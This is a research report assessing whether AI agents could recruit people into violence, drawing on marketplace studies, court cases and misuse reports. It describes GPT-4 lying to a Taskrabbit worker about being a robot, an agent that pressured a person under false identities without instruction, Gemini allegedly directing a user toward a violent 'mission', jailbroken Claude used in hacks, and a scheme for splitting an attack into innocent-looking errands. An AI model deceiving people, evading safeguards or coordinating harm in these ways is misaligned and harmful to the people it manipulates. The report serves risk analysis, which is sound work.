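All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to disclose that they are AI. The finding about friendly messages is more likely to apply to newer models, because the harm lies in the overall plan and a model may be given only its own part. An agent running the operation would be easier to catch, since it has to discuss the fire at some point.

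### From an app to an arson

Installing an app takes a few seconds, while a request to commit arson may be very easy to refuse. The size of an effect on app installs is therefore almost no evidence of its size on people's willingness to commit arson.

In the previous section's hypothetical country, 200 of 10 million adults would commit arson for a stranger. If a conversation with an AI raised willingness by 19.7 percentage points, as it did for petitions, the country would have nearly two million willing arsonists, which is absurd. If it instead doubled each person's odds of agreeing, there would be about 400. If it only affected people who were already willing, there would still be 200, though more of them might go through with it. We cannot tell from the experiments which of the last two is closer to the truth.

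Researchers can't settle whether language models can persuade people to cause physical harm by asking volunteers to commit a crime. Akbulut and colleagues write that it is not defensible to induce real harm in experiments on people, so they used invented investment funds and supplements and explained the deception afterwards. Gressel and colleagues ran their study for only a week to limit emotional attachment, and watched the chats for signs of distress.

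Staging a crime and stopping it at the last moment would not solve the problem either. Participants could be distressed to learn what they had been willing to do. The result would also be hard to interpret. Some people who know that a university is running the study may assume that nobody will get hurt and agree more readily than they would in real life, while others may refuse because researchers are watching.

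Scam operations, which have a strong financial reason to automate persuasion, provide some indirect evidence. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. All 34 of those interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies, which counts as assisting in the terms used here. The researchers heard of no operation that had handed the whole trust-building stage to an AI, and insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper. The operations also left the final request for money to their most experienced staff, which suggests that the request is the hardest part to automate, at least in fraud. However, the prices and abilities of models have changed since then.

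A criminal investigation could provide better evidence without researchers having to ask anyone to commit a crime. If police seized an AI handler's complete records, including its conversations with people who refused, researchers could calculate how often people agreed to each kind of task and compare that with the rate for a human handler making similar offers.

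## Marketplaces where AI agents hire people

### The CAPTCHA test of 2023

Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested what the model could do in the world without a body. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model asked a worker on Taskrabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

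The test showed that a language model could get a stranger to do something it couldn't do itself, and that it would lie to get that help without anyone telling it to. A researcher operated the web browser for GPT-4 and gave it hints, so the test did not show that the model could hire people on its own. It also showed nothing about recruiting people for harm, because the worker thought this was a small favour for somebody who could not see well.

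### How RentAHuman works

Software could hire people long before GPT-4. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, let programs post work through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. Its workers did tasks at a computer, such as checking data and answering surveys. Amazon announced that it would close the service on 30 September 2026. RentAHuman also lets software hire people, but for work in the physical world. Its founders are Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

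RentAHuman explains on its home page how a job works. The poster describes the task, the place, the budget and the proof required. People apply, and the poster picks one of them or lets an AI agent pick. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photograph. Once the poster approves it, the marketplace releases the payment it has been holding in escrow. An agent can connect to the marketplace directly, so nobody has to operate the browser for it as the researcher did for GPT-4.

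"El Money", the handler in the London arson case, followed much the same routine, except that Roman Lavrynovych had to trust him to pay, and he never did. Escrow is supposed to prevent that problem, but it did not always work on RentAHuman.

The marketplace paid workers in stablecoins at launch, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By July its payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to an Iranian lawyer who had signed up and wrote JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The site offered the lawyer no jobs because it blocked jobs for people in Iran.

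### What reporters found

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself on the site for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs. One poster offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but never replied. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic for a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email, which he found off-putting. He earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

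An AI handler's persistence can evidently annoy the person it is trying to recruit. This case involved only one agent and one reporter, and a better-designed agent might stop before it becomes annoying.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, which questioned whether anyone was getting hired at all. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, had found that anyone could download the site's internal data without a password. Every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest had no details filled in, which leaves at most about 33,000 that an agent could have used to choose somebody.

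Die Zeit also looked into Memeothy, a bot that had reportedly hired several people through the site. Three of them admitted they had contacted the bot themselves and made the deals in direct messages on X. When the newspaper wrote to Memeothy, the replies took more than a week, which suggests a person was writing them.

Artificial Studio sells AI tools and has an interest in making a much-hyped company look bad. Its claim that the whole operation is a scheme to inflate the value of a web address goes further than the evidence, which is largely a post in which Liteplo joked or boasted about a profitable "domain trade". The zero bookings are more convincing because they fit what Rogers experienced, though the field may have counted only direct bookings and not workers who answered a job post.

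### What the company has become

RentAHuman is still operating. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it in spring 2026, describes it in the website profile *RentAHuman* as a three-person company in San Francisco. The company says it collects data for AI and robotics companies, for example by having people record their household chores, and has tried out a laundromat managed by AI. Its home page also offers user testing and people to hold signs on busy corners.

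Liteplo reports 500,000 users and revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks of the launch. That revenue did not necessarily come from hiring. Artificial Studio mentions a "verification" service that charged workers $10 a month with the promise of showing them to agents more often, and 2,000 subscribers would have brought in the full $20,000.

The site's user numbers also don't show how many users are real or would still answer a message. The site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups when the Iranian lawyer wrote about it in July, and its home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

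### The first 303 job posts

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, February 2026) is the most detailed study of what people and programs ask for on the site. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 job posts from the marketplace's first weeks. Two coders independently judged which posts were relevant to security, then sorted those into classes of abuse. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.86 for security relevance and 0.81 for class of abuse.

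| Class | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Signing up at a cryptocurrency exchange through somebody's link |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Posing as another person in job interviews |
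| Getting past login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

The median pay for such work was $25 per worker. Violence is not one of the six classes, and most of the serious cases are online fraud. The largest class is also the mildest, and includes requests to photograph a glacier and to bring somebody a cold drink. Few people would call either request abuse without knowing more.

The marketplace had far more willing workers than real jobs. The 303 posts attracted 29,953 applications, or about 99 each, but posters filled only 0.8% of the places on offer.

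Suspicious jobs did not put these workers off much. One of the posts about opening accounts had 841 views and 87 applications, so about one viewer in ten applied, compared with one in 19 across the marketplace. The job was easy to do from home, which may explain the difference, and some applicants may not have realised anything was wrong with it. Applying is also free. Unlike most police files, however, these figures include people who ignored the offer.

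Mehta and Deshkumar also tested the payment system. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application, so the escrow was never used and no money arrived. The same thing may have happened to many others, since 35 of the 37 jobs marked "completed" had no worker assigned. It is equally possible that somebody closed those posts without getting any work done.

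### Who or what posted the jobs

Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) came through what the study calls programmatic channels, meaning that a program sent them instead of someone filling in a form on the website. This does not necessarily mean that a third of the jobs came from AI agents.

There is good evidence that software was involved in many of the 99. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Several accounts reused the same template. In some posts, the address where workers were supposed to send their results works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person reading the post would probably have caught. But a short script with no AI could do all of this on a human's instructions. Even where a language model wrote the post, somebody may have told it exactly what to ask for.

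The real share of automated posts could be higher or lower than 32.7%, which Mehta and Deshkumar call a lower bound. That figure leaves out agents that used the website like a human, but it may include people, who they note can use the programmatic channels directly. The automated share was probably falling, since programmatic posts made up only 24.3% after the first week.

Workers had even less information about who was posting. The marketplace labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every programmatic one, and one account used three different names.

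A later study found the labels in wider use. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and excluded advertisements and other posts that offered no job. Of the remaining 779 listings, 72 had a label that identified the poster as an agent or bot, or linked the poster to one. Posters choose some of these labels and the platform assigns others, so the labels don't prove that an AI acted alone.

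Three-quarters of the listings with an agent or bot label required the worker to do something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. One would expect this difference if agents hire people mainly for tasks the agents can't do themselves. However, the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

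In May, physical work was common regardless of who posted it, appearing in 48.5% of the 779 listings. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar had found only 14 posts that required a worker to be at a particular place. The market may have moved towards physical jobs, which would fit the company's work for robotics firms. But the two studies also measured different things, since some physical work, such as recording yourself doing the dishes, doesn't require going anywhere.

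### The screening test

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting signs of abuse and applied them to all 303 posts. The signs include requests to open accounts, shared passwords, payment outside the marketplace, and many places at a very low price. The rules flagged 52 posts, only one of which was harmless. According to the study, the marketplace had no visible moderation at the time, and posts asking for accounts in bulk stayed up until they expired.

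The low false-alarm rate, one in 52 flagged posts, is hard to reconcile with the study's other counts. The screening test counts 51 of the flagged posts as abusive, but the six classes of abuse contain only 35 posts. At least 16 posts therefore counted as abusive in the test without belonging to any class. The rule about many places at a low price is credited with 34 correct hits by itself. The coders may have marked some posts as relevant to security without putting them in a class, but the study does not explain the gap.

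The test of the rules was also easy, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the posts and then tried them on the same posts. They argue correctly that writing the rules after labelling kept the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels and posts could still influence the rules. A fair test would use posts that Mehta and Deshkumar had never seen.

The bigger problem for physical harm is that none of the seven rules was designed to catch reconnaissance, the one class that includes watching places and finding people. The rules would flag a reconnaissance post only if it also had another suspicious feature, such as asking the worker to make contact outside the marketplace. The test is therefore decent evidence that simple rules can catch crude fraud, but almost no evidence about whether they can catch errands that could help somebody prepare an attack.

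### What an errand tells the worker

One post in the February data, from an account called "Clawdia" that was connected to an AI agent, asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 7:30 p.m. with a cold soft drink. It was most likely a joke or a demonstration. But a worker who took the job would learn the time, the place and the drink, but not the reason for the job. Someone who wanted to find out whether the man would be there could have posted the same request.

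Another post asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. This request should worry a worker more, because a stalker would want the same thing, though so might a process server or an old friend.

Most errands are even less suspicious. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists jobs such as attending a meeting, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. Even a careful worker might not be able to tell from such a post what the results were for.

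The lawyer writing in JURIST imagines a man exploiting this by asking an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent divides the work among strangers, each of whom reports one ordinary fact without knowing that he is helping to follow someone. Only the agent and the man have all the information, and it is doubtful that the law could hold any of the workers responsible.

This scenario is hypothetical, and dividing up the work has limits. It suits gathering information, because looking at a building is the same act whatever the reason for it. Arson can't be divided the same way, because somebody has to light the fire and will know they are doing it. Petro Pochynok, the helper in the first London fire, ran off as soon as he saw what was happening. An agent that hired only unwitting workers could prepare many attacks but would still need a willing person to carry out most of them.

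Deliveries are the exception. Ukrainian authorities say the woman who carried a bomb to soldiers in Mykolaiv had been told that the bag contained money. To her, the task looked like any other delivery, and RentAHuman advertises package collection among its services. An attack arranged this way would still need someone to build the bomb and get it to the courier.

### Rules on other marketplaces

Several marketplaces prohibit violent jobs. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bans threats, stalking and instructions to harm people or property. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* bans jobs that plan or facilitate violence, and the company uses AI to check every post against its rules.

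Checks like these should stop posts that openly advertise for an arsonist. They will be much less effective against the post about the drink in Barcelona, because nothing in its text is objectionable. A marketplace would have a better chance of catching such jobs if it compared all the jobs from one account, because three requests to observe the same person would stand out even if each looked innocent.

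For now there are few places to post such jobs. When YeckehZaare searched two of RentAHuman's competitors in May, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

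## Cases where an AI system moved a person toward harm

The abuse on RentAHuman was mostly fraud, so evidence about AI and physical harm has to come mainly from AI companies' misuse reports and court cases. These sources vary a lot in reliability. A judge has made findings about one of the cases below, while another still consists of allegations in a lawsuit.

### Scammers and spies who use language models

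The best-documented use of AI to draw in strangers is a dating scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what he was looking for and sent him to Telegram. Automated messages and workers using ChatGPT kept him talking there, and then a "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment.

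Recruitment for sabotage often follows a similar path, from an advert to a private chat to a series of growing demands. In the scam, an AI chatbot dealt with the men by itself at the first stage. By the time of the large payments, AI was only helping a human mentor write and translate messages.

OpenAI could read what the scammers typed into its models, so its account of their methods is fairly reliable. Its estimate that they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month is less reliable because it is based on the scammers' own figures. OpenAI thought that targeted advertising did much to attract victims, and that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor in any of the operations it studied.

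The same OpenAI report describes a possible case of spying, in which the users of a few accounts had a language model draft emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The emails resembled attempts at social engineering, or manipulating people into giving away information or access. OpenAI inferred that the users were in mainland China, partly because they wrote in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong uses traditional ones.

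According to Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026), several European intelligence services are testing an AI tool to find people they might recruit as spies inside Russia's intelligence services. The tool searches data from Bauman University, which trains Russian military intelligence officers. It is unclear whether the tool works.

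None of these cases involves violence. As of early December 2026, no public source appears to document a state, gang or Com network using a language model to run recruitment for violence. Officials, including Catherine De Bolle when she led Europol, have linked AI to such recruitment, but in general terms. At least one handler has probably used a language model to translate a message, since scammers do it every day and handlers often write to people in other countries, but this is an inference.

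AI companies' reports would also miss many cases, because each company sees only what happens on its own models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The campaign apparently went ahead anyway, and OpenAI learned this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it.

Criminals also seem to be mostly adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

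Press reports can make AI's role look larger than it is. In October 2026, *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* (2026), a Czech news report from Novinky, described the FSB's claim that Ukraine had recruited young Russians through a dating "chatbot". The FSB had already blamed the same Telegram bot in July, and even by the FSB's account, human agents did the persuading. *Recruited via Telegram* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that by late October the FSB had raised its count of detained users from 46 to 56.

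### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

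Three weeks before his arrest, Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions. He called his companion Sarai. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, they exchanged more than 5,000 messages, which averages over 200 a day.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) makes clear that the chatbot did not give Chail the idea of killing the Queen. He had thought of it earlier in 2021, mainly as revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

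Sarai's replies pushed him both toward harm and away from it. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, the chatbot said it did not think so. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day, and it replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

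Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. The one treating him said his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. The one instructed by the prosecution said the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions but did not decide how much the chatbot had contributed. He did find that Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app and would join her after his death.

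Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this. The chatbot may therefore have both strengthened his resolve and helped to stop him. Its influence is hard to separate from his illness, because he had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and the app were the same person.

Chail was pursuing his own plan, so this was not recruitment. The case is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot can become part of a violent plan. It is weaker evidence about what an AI handler could do, because the chatbot told Chail to live, which a handler working toward the attack would not have done.

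### Gavalas v. Google

Chail brought his plan to the chatbot, but a lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, gave a user a violent plan he did not already have.

Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, after the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Jonathan had started using Gemini for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). In a passage of the suit quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Joel Gavalas alleges that two months of conversations ended in a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

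The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. It also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*). *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Gavalas went to an area near Miami International Airport in late September 2025, wearing tactical gear and armed with knives. According to the suit, Gemini had sent him there to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and Gavalas killed himself a few days later.

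Google expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the claims. It said that it builds Gemini to avoid encouraging violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". In the statement, as O'Brien reports it, Google neither confirmed nor denied the airport mission. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026.

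If the allegations are true, the case comes close to originating, because the model supplied the target, the place and the reason, and no human had asked for an attack. It still isn't recruitment in the full sense, because Gemini did not seek out someone to carry out a task, and Gavalas had opened the app for his own purposes. Gemini may also have been continuing a story that he took literally. That would matter in deciding whether the model had an aim of its own, but the danger to any truck driver who arrived would have been the same.

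The alleged journey is a far bigger step than signing a petition or installing an app, the actions researchers have measured in experiments. Gavalas apparently made the journey without any promise of money. But according to the suit, he had lost touch with reality over weeks of conversation. A gang that needs someone to commit arson on a particular day could hardly rely on finding a person in that state. The case is therefore evidence that a model may be able to direct someone towards violence, but not that it could do so often or on demand.

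According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, he sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate and it responded as if it had looked the plate up in a database. False details like this may have drawn him in by making a delusion more convincing. But the truck seems to have been imaginary too, which may have prevented an attack because there was nobody at the airport to attack. A human instigator who used a model to direct someone could supply a real target.

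O'Brien mentions another lawsuit, in which the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her. That suit, too, concerns a user who was already unwell.

A school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 provides less evidence about persuasion. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities", and she got around the ban with a second account. The ban suggests that OpenAI had detected signs of violence in how she used the first account, but it does not show that ChatGPT encouraged her.

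### Agents that act on their own

AI agents already carry out long tasks for people with harmful aims, but the known examples are in hacking. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a hacker allegedly used agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies for an estimated $5,000, or less than $50 per company. In this report's terms, the agents were operating. Hacking suits agents because they can do all of it on a computer, without persuading a stranger to go anywhere.

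Agents have also hacked and deceived without being told to. Technology companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations on their own, according to PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), disclosed in August 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a real person without instructions to do so. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the test conditions differed from those in which the public uses such models. The AISI case is stronger evidence of unprompted deception than GPT-4's lie to a Taskrabbit worker in 2023, but the agent did not hire anyone or try to cause physical harm.

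A limited search of news from September to early December 2026 found no report of an AI agent hiring or directing a person to cause physical harm.

### What is missing from the record

| Case | How well established | AI's part | Why it is not AI-run recruitment for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian dating scam | Reported by OpenAI, with its scale unverified | Operating at first, then assisting | The aim was theft |
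| Chail and Replika | Proved in court, except for how much the chatbot influenced him | Encouraged and discouraged his own plan | There was no instigator at a distance |
| Gavalas and Gemini | Alleged | Close to originating | Gemini was not looking for a recruit |
| Hacks of more than 100 companies | Alleged | Operating | The agents did not need a proxy |
| AI Security Institute test | Reported by the institute | Unprompted deception | Nobody was hired, and the aim was not physical harm |

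Most of the parts of an AI-run attack have been documented, but in separate cases. No documented case includes a person who wanted an attack, an AI agent that found and directed a proxy, and a proxy who carried it out. There is also no documented case of an agent trying this and failing, which would help show which steps are hard.

An AI system could have recruited a human proxy to cause physical harm without anyone knowing. Police who arrest a proxy can read the messages on his phone, but the messages don't show whether a person or a model wrote them, and investigators never identify many of the handlers.

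The lack of known cases is stronger evidence if investigators would often notice an AI handler. If they had a one-in-twenty chance of noticing in each case, there would be about a 60% chance that ten attacks run by AI agents had all gone undetected, but less than a 1% chance that 100 had. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, but unless the true figure is much lower, AI-run recruitment for violence is probably still rare.

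## Whether automation would produce more attacks

As far as anyone knows, AI-run recruitment for violence is too rare for researchers to measure its effect on the number of attacks. Predictions of a large rise therefore depend on an argument with five premises:

1. Handlers' time limits how many people an instigator can approach and direct.
2. AI agents can do a handler's work well enough.
3. Approaching more people leads to more completed attacks.
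4. Instigators can obtain models that will do this work.
5. Detection will not grow as fast as recruitment.

Each premise can be partly true. If agents could do only half of a handler's work, attacks might still increase, but by less. The dispute is about how large the increase would be, since almost any new communication tool helps criminals a little.

### Whether handlers are short of time

Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, moved to Syria and recruited people at home through Facebook and Telegram. His manner was informal and personal, and he reportedly helped radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar in Selangor. *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that this kind of recruitment takes a lot of work and is hard to repeat at scale.

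Staff time also seems to limit online fraud. Gressel and colleagues mapped a scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of whom contacted strangers and won their trust through text messages. These workers dropped unpromising people early so they could spend more time on the others.

But recruiters for violence already reach very large audiences. Privet Bot, the account that had also been in touch with Dylan Earl, was advertised at least eight times on a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers in the year before OCCRP wrote to it. Europol says that criminals are recruiting children at an "industrial scale", as Katersky and colleagues reported, and nothing suggests that the criminals needed AI agents for this.

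Directing the people who agree may not take long either. If a handler can guide ten recruits at once and each stays for a month, that handler would direct 120 recruits a year. ICCT and GLOBSEC know of 151 Russian incidents in Europe over four years, or about 38 a year. Even if the true number is several times higher, a small office could direct them all.

The best reply is that handlers spend most of their time on people who never do anything. If one conversation in 100 led to an attack, 38 attacks would take 3,800 conversations a year, or about 15 per working day, which a few people could manage. If the rate were one in 1,000, they would need about 150 per working day, and an AI agent would save them a lot of work. Nobody outside the Russian services seems to know the real rate, so it is unclear whether this argument applies to Russia. It applies more clearly to a single person with a grudge,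 who has only his own spare time to recruit someone.

### Whether agents can do the work

In the experiments, an AI agent won more trust in a week of chatting than a trained human did. Models also remove the language barrier. The Indonesian extremist Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation by translating al-Qaeda and Islamic State texts from Arabic while in prison, according to RSIS. A language model can translate such texts in seconds and hold a conversation in a language that the instigator doesn't speak.

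A handler also needs skills that no experiment has tested, such as noticing that a recruit is lying or calming someone who panics. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam bosses keep the final stage for senior staff because it requires skills like these. Some criminals have also noticed weaknesses in how AI chats. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. One user wrote in the spring of 2025 that other people's AI-run romance accounts were easy to spot by asking a complicated question.

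That comment is more than a year and a half old, and models have improved a lot since. Human handlers also set a low standard for an agent to meet. "El Money" sent his recruit to film a car that was no longer there, and never paid him. Some recruits may not mind working for a machine, since thousands of people applied for jobs on RentAHuman, which openly advertises AI employers.

The premise is therefore probably true for simple tasks where little goes wrong, but much less certain for attacks in which the handler has to make a difficult decision while the recruit waits.

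### Whether more approaches mean more attacks

The following numbers are invented. A human handler approaches 10,000 people, and 5% of them reply. Of those who reply, 10% agree to carry out an attack. Of those who agree, 40% act, and half of the attacks succeed. The result is ten successful attacks.

An AI agent then approaches ten times as many people. Each of the last three rows keeps that larger number and changes one other thing.

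| Scenario | Approached | Reply | Agree | Act | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human handler | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| AI agent, nothing else changes | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Only 2% of those who reply agree | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| The instigator can pay only 30 people | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 30 | 15 |
| Only 10% of attacks succeed | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 20 |

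The success rate of one half has some support. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that about half of the 45 terrorist attacks recorded in the EU in 2025 failed or were foiled, though most of those attackers were probably not hired. The other shares are guesses.

Ten times as many approaches would produce ten times as many attacks only if the extra 90,000 people were as willing as the first 10,000. They probably would not be, because a sensible recruiter starts where willing people gather. In the third row, the first 10,000 people supply 50 recruits and the other 90,000 supply only 50 more.

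People may also get tired of being approached. Romance scammers wrote on the forums that AI had made potential victims warier of automated messages, and that some lonely people now turned to chatbots for company instead. Hughes and colleagues call this saturation, meaning a method earns less as more people use it. If AI agents flooded job chats with vague offers of easy money, readers might learn to ignore them.

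An instigator who has 500 volunteers but can pay for only 30 jobs can use the larger pool to choose better people. If that raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, he would get 24 successful attacks instead of 15. Some instigators aren't limited by money at all. Com networks offer mostly status instead of money, and a handler who never intends to pay can hire as many people as will believe him.

In all three of the less favourable scenarios, a tenfold increase in approaches leads to between one and a half times and twice as many attacks. The later shares together would have to fall by 90% to cancel out the increase in approaches. So the premise is probably true in a weak form. More approaches would lead to more attacks, but attacks would increase by a much smaller factor.

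### Whether instigators can get a willing model

When researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks, eight of the ten mainstream chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. The paper also describes how Chinese hackers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 and used it against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases.

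The forum posts are more encouraging, because after 2024 users complained that it was hard to find a jailbreak (a way of making a model ignore its safety rules) that worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a determined person can get around safeguards, but that the extra cost and trouble make it difficult to build a large operation on top of a model. They found that forum members mostly talked about "dark AI" models and played with them.

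However, their study covers the open cybercrime underground and leaves out state services and major crime groups. A state can employ engineers to run a freely available model on its own computers, where no company can withdraw it. A recruiter also may not need to defeat safeguards for every message, since much of a handler's conversation looks harmless. Safeguards therefore probably hinder individuals with no technical skill the most and do little to stop a state.

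### Whether detection keeps up

Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance at RUSI, says in its *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money moves quickly while legal cooperation between countries is slow, and that Europe was slow to recognise separate incidents as one campaign. If an AI agent handled ten times as many recruits, police would still have to interview witnesses and get warrants, without a matching increase in detectives.

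But approaching more people also gives more people the chance to report the recruiter. If one in 1,000 of the people approached in the invented example went to the police, police would receive ten reports about the human handler and 100 about the AI agent. Investigators could compare the 100 reports and might discover that a single operation was behind them, though this would be harder if the agent worded every message differently. Hughes and colleagues warn that generative AI weakens defences that look for repeated text, but also note that police may be able to watch criminals through the chatbots they use.

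Police could also use AI agents, as decoys that answer suspicious advertisements and pretend to be interested. Reporters from several newsrooms have already done this by hand. In the example, 500 people agree to carry out an attack. If 4,500 decoys also agreed, only one in ten apparent recruits would be real.

These decoys would waste most of a human handler's working day. An AI agent has plenty of time, but the decoys would still help police by collecting information. Even a decoy that lasted only until the agent named a target would show police which building to protect. However, the law may restrict how far police can go in encouraging an offence, and an investigator still has to follow up on the information they collect.

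Finding suspicious activity is probably easier to automate than stopping it. Cook reports that in June and July 2026, investigators from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to the Com. Taskforce GRIMM made nearly 300 arrests in roughly its first 14 months. If recruitment suddenly increased tenfold, detection might keep up while arrests fell behind. The premise is therefore most likely to be true in the first months of a change, before police and platforms have adapted.

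### Dividing a plan among strangers

An agent might increase the number of simple attacks, and by coordinating several recruits it might also make possible attacks that a lone recruit could not carry out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical agent that splits a whole criminal plan, not just watching the target, into legal jobs for strangers.

If a plan were divided among workers who each knew only their own task, the parts that look innocent would not require people willing to do harm. The shortage of such people is one of the main limits on recruitment. No worker could betray the whole plan, either. Human organisers can already hide a purpose from their helpers, but keeping track of dozens of people who must not learn what the others are doing is tedious. An AI agent could do it without getting tired or confusing two of them.

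A plan that depends on more people has more ways to fail. If a plan needs five people and each has an 80% chance of doing the right thing at the right time, the chance that all five do so is about 33%. With ten people, it falls to about 11%. These figures assume that the failures are independent and that every person's part is essential. Hiring spare people would help, but each would cost money and could become suspicious.

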